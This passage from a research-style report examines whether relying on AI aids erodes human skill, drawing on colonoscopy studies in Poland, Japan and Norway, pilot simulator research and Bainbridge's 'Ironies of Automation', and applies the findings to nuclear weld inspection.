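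Clinics also used the early software differently. The radiologist read the mammogram and then looked at the software's marks, which gave them something extra to check on nearly every examination. In MASAI, the newer software was used to limit second readings to the riskiest mammograms, and in PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared in only about 1.5% of examinations. An alert this rare is easier to take seriously, provided that it is often right.

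The comparison groups differed too. American radiologists usually read alone and already recalled almost one healthy woman in ten, while the European programs that used the aids had two readers and recalled far fewer. Because the better software, the different arrangement and the European setting were introduced together, these studies can't show how much each contributed. A trial that gave the newer software to single readers in the old arrangement would help separate their effects.

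## Before-and-after studies of skill

The breast-screening trials measured how well radiologists did with software, but they did not test whether the same radiologists later became worse without it. Researchers call this loss of skill deskilling. Deskilling would matter in inspection because analysts still have to read some data unaided after a plant adopts an algorithm. The plant may switch to a probe that the software is not approved for, and somebody has to read unflagged data occasionally to find out what the algorithm misses. At Ringhals, that job would fall to analysts who relied on the flags from the start of their second outage.

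### Lost skill, lower effort and skill never learned

An analyst who does badly without the algorithm may have lost skill and no longer recognize cracks she once would have. Or she may be as skilled as ever but search less carefully because she is used to the software catching what she misses. If she is new to the job, she may never have learned to read inspection data unaided.

Comparing analysts' unaided scores from before and after the algorithm arrives can't separate these causes. A better study would randomly assign experienced analysts to work with or without the algorithm for some months, and test everyone without flags at the start and the end. Some known flaws would appear in an announced test, to measure what analysts can do when they try, and others would be hidden in ordinary work, to measure what they normally do. Newcomers need a separate trial, in which half train with flags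 and half without.

| Cause | Announced unaided test | Hidden flaws in unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Hit rate falls | Hit rate falls |
| Lower effort | Little change | Hit rate falls |
| Skill never learned | Newcomers trained with flags do worse than those trained without | Same |

The studies of doctors and pilots each have only part of this design.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators who supervise automated industrial plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

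1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest.
2. Most of what is left is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. Skills fade without use. Operators who were once experienced but have only been monitoring may handle the plant like beginners, and they find it harder to recall knowledge that they seldom use.
4. Operators take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
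5. Automation therefore leaves people the hardest cases while removing the practice that would prepare them.

She added that the first operators of automated plants still relied on skills they had learned by hand, which later generations would not have. Operators may need more training as failures become rarer.

The fourth premise fits inspection less well than the others. Plant operators may have minutes or seconds to act, while an analyst can keep a puzzling echo on the screen and ask a colleague. Pre-screening also reduces some kinds of practice more than others. Reading the 78 penetrations in the US field trial by hand would take about 117 hours, at 90 minutes each. With the algorithm it took five hours. Analysts who work this way still get plenty of practice at deciding whether a suspicious echo is a crack, but hardly any at searching through clean data. If Bainbridge is right, their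 skill at searching should decline before their skill at judging echoes.

### From following flags to losing skill

Automation bias may lead to a loss of skill, but the two are distinct, since an analyst could accept a wrong flag today and read well unaided tomorrow. In the proposed explanation, the analyst searches less in areas without flags, so she makes fewer judgments of her own and has fewer of them corrected. Over time she forgets how much normal welds vary and becomes worse at telling an odd but harmless echo from a crack.

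There is some evidence that people search less when they have a computer aid. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during bowel examinations when AI was marking growths. It also cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Both results concern people who had an aid or expected one, so neither demonstrates a lasting loss of skill.

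The argument about corrections is weaker for inspection than for many other jobs. Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, but inspectors seldom learned whether they were right even before they used algorithms. A good algorithm might give them more feedback by flagging a crack they had just passed over. None of these studies measured inspectors' memory of normal variation.

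People may also put the freed attention to good use, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. A doctor who spends less effort watching for growths might spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills decay while they still need them.

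### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence of deskilling. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was used. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change, when staff were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

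| Period and method | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' sex, age (60 or older versus younger) and alarm symptoms, and allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

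The adenoma detection rate is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. A fall can mean that endoscopists missed more or that there was less to find. The last row of the table gives some reason to suspect that something besides skill changed. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it is not, either the loss of skill outweighed the help from AI, or detection would have fallen even without a loss of skill.

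Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same figures, about trials that compare aided with unaided examinations. If doctors do get worse at unaided work once they also use AI, these trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unaided group performs below its old level.

The flow of patients certainly changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may hurry, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. But the rise probably overstates the extra work, because the counts exclude the screening examinations that had stopped.

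Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment should remove much of the effect of these differences, but it split age only at 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

Detection fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, which looks like regression to the mean (unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). But that could explain the overall fall only if the endoscopists had happened to do unusually well in the earlier period. The fall was also concentrated among the five women, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

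Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as grounds for a hypothesis. The Polish researchers said much the same in reply to their critics. If AI did cause the drop, reduced effort seems a likelier mechanism than lost skill, because the endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

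### Follow-up in Japan and Norway

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a Japanese center for three years. The center had put AI in half of its examination rooms, so the endoscopists continued to work both with and without it, as in Poland. Across 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline. It improved among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates and stayed about the same among the others.

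Three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but points out that the team included developers of the AI system. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the two groups of patients may have been less similar after matching than they seemed.

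*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful follow-up because it continued after the AI was removed. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

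| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they were using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain in either group. They suggest that the fall seen in Poland may disappear once people stop using AI altogether.

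That would fit lower effort, since an endoscopist who knows the software is gone for good has reason to concentrate again. It would also fit a real loss of skill that people recover with practice. Most of the experienced endoscopists did around 100 examinations or more in the last phase, and an average over so many could hide a poor start. Each endoscopist's first 20 examinations after the AI was removed would be more informative, if there were enough endoscopists for a reliable average.

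The Norwegian result doesn't exclude a moderate loss either. For experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval for the odds after AI runs from 0.76 to 1.12 times the odds before, so a true fall from 28% to about 23% is possible. The researchers also ignored polyps under 5 millimeters. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the missed adenomas may have been mostly small. The Norwegian measure could fail to capture such a loss.

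The study had no comparison group of inexperienced endoscopists who learned without AI. About 17 months passed between the inexperienced endoscopists' first and last phases, and they might have improved more over that time if they had never used AI. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so none had learned with AI from the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

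### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators where the correct answer is known. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) begins with an Airbus crew who switched off the autopilot in good weather over England. After missing the start of their descent, they tried to recover by hand. The aircraft wandered, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators considered the pilot's manual flying inadequate.

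Ebbatson then had airline pilots fly a demanding task by hand in a simulator, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them to be poor. Performance, especially control of airspeed, depended on how much hand flying pilots had done recently, not over their whole careers. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) also reported this finding in a journal article, *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*. The finding suggests that the benefit of practice fades, although pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

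Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, separated hand flying from the reasoning that goes with it. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. When they steered by hand along a route the flight computer had calculated, they mostly stayed close to it. But during the busy period after an abandoned landing, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

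The pilots had more trouble when they had to track the route themselves with radio beacons, or notice a failed instrument without a warning. When they flew by hand along the computer's route, they strayed from about 10% of their assigned altitudes during arrival, by under 1,000 feet on average. When they navigated by beacon instead, they strayed from 16%, by nearly 4,700 feet on average.

This doesn't prove that reasoning fades faster, because the pilots had practiced the two skills unequally. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practiced navigating by beacon. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is a better test. Researchers trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures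 and keeping track of their position.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with the least automation. The pilots whose minds wandered more when automation was flying tended to do worse at the reasoning tasks. They may have lost skill because they stopped following the flight, though the experiment can't rule out that weaker navigators found the flight harder to follow.

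It is hard to say which of these skills is closer to reading ultrasonic data. Judging an echo takes reasoning and memory, which suggests that this ability would fade faster. Scanning a display systematically is more like scanning instruments, a skill pilots retained. Neither simulator study of airline pilots tested them before they began using automation, so both studies infer a loss from differences in practice or between tasks.

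### Almost no evidence from inspectors

No published study appears to have measured inspectors' unaided hit rates before and after they worked with an algorithm. Bertović's trainees had never read such data before, so they had no skill to lose, and the airport experiments were too short. The Ringhals analysts took their qualification test with the flags visible, so even if they were tested without flags now, there would be no earlier unaided score for comparison.

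Screening software for steam-generator data was already in wide use when Bakhtiari and colleagues tested it in 2016, so a lack of exposure doesn't explain the gap. An airport could probably start such a study soonest, because it already projects fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags. It could introduce explosives-detection software for a randomly chosen group of screeners, have them work some shifts without it, and compare their hit rates on those shifts with those of colleagues who never used it.

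### Keeping up unaided skill

The obvious remedy for skill loss is to have people regularly work without the aid. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice as a substitute. The results for pilots with recent hand-flying experience support her. For a reactor lid with 78 penetrations, reading eight of them in full, chosen at random, would take about 12 hours. This would bring the whole job from 5 hours to roughly 17, still far less than the 117 needed to read all 78 in full.

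But the Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their unaided detection fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. Practice on clean data also teaches an analyst what normal welds look like but shows her few cracks.

Blind test items would fill that gap. An inspection team could insert recorded flaws into some of the data that analysts read without flags, then tell each analyst which ones she missed. Knowing that any recording might contain a test flaw should also discourage low effort. As in the laboratory experiments with extra targets, the benefit would probably be limited to the kinds of flaw inserted. The team should not deliberately add errors to the algorithm's flags. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, and cited a study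 in which performance was worse with computer assistance because operators made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking.

Test items can reveal a fall in skill across a team much sooner than in one person. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, a team would need about 290 readings of known flaws before adopting the algorithm and 290 afterward, assuming the readings are independent. Ten analysts could supply these by each reading about 30 flaws before and 30 after. For one analyst reading 30 flaws, the same drop would be from 24 flaws found to 21, which could easily be luck. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, which is sensible because a good score with AI can hide poor performance without it.

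The usual proposal for newcomers is to train them on raw data before they see any flags. Bainbridge argued that people neither fully understand nor remember what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises, so trainees would need to read whole recordings with known flaws and then find out which ones they missed. A utility could require them to pass an unaided test before giving them access to the algorithm. Nobody has compared this approach with training on flags from the start, and the Norwegian trainees' results can't be used to do so because they had all begun without AI. Such a trial would be easiest to run now, while there are still plenty of instructors who learned to read a whole recording themselves.
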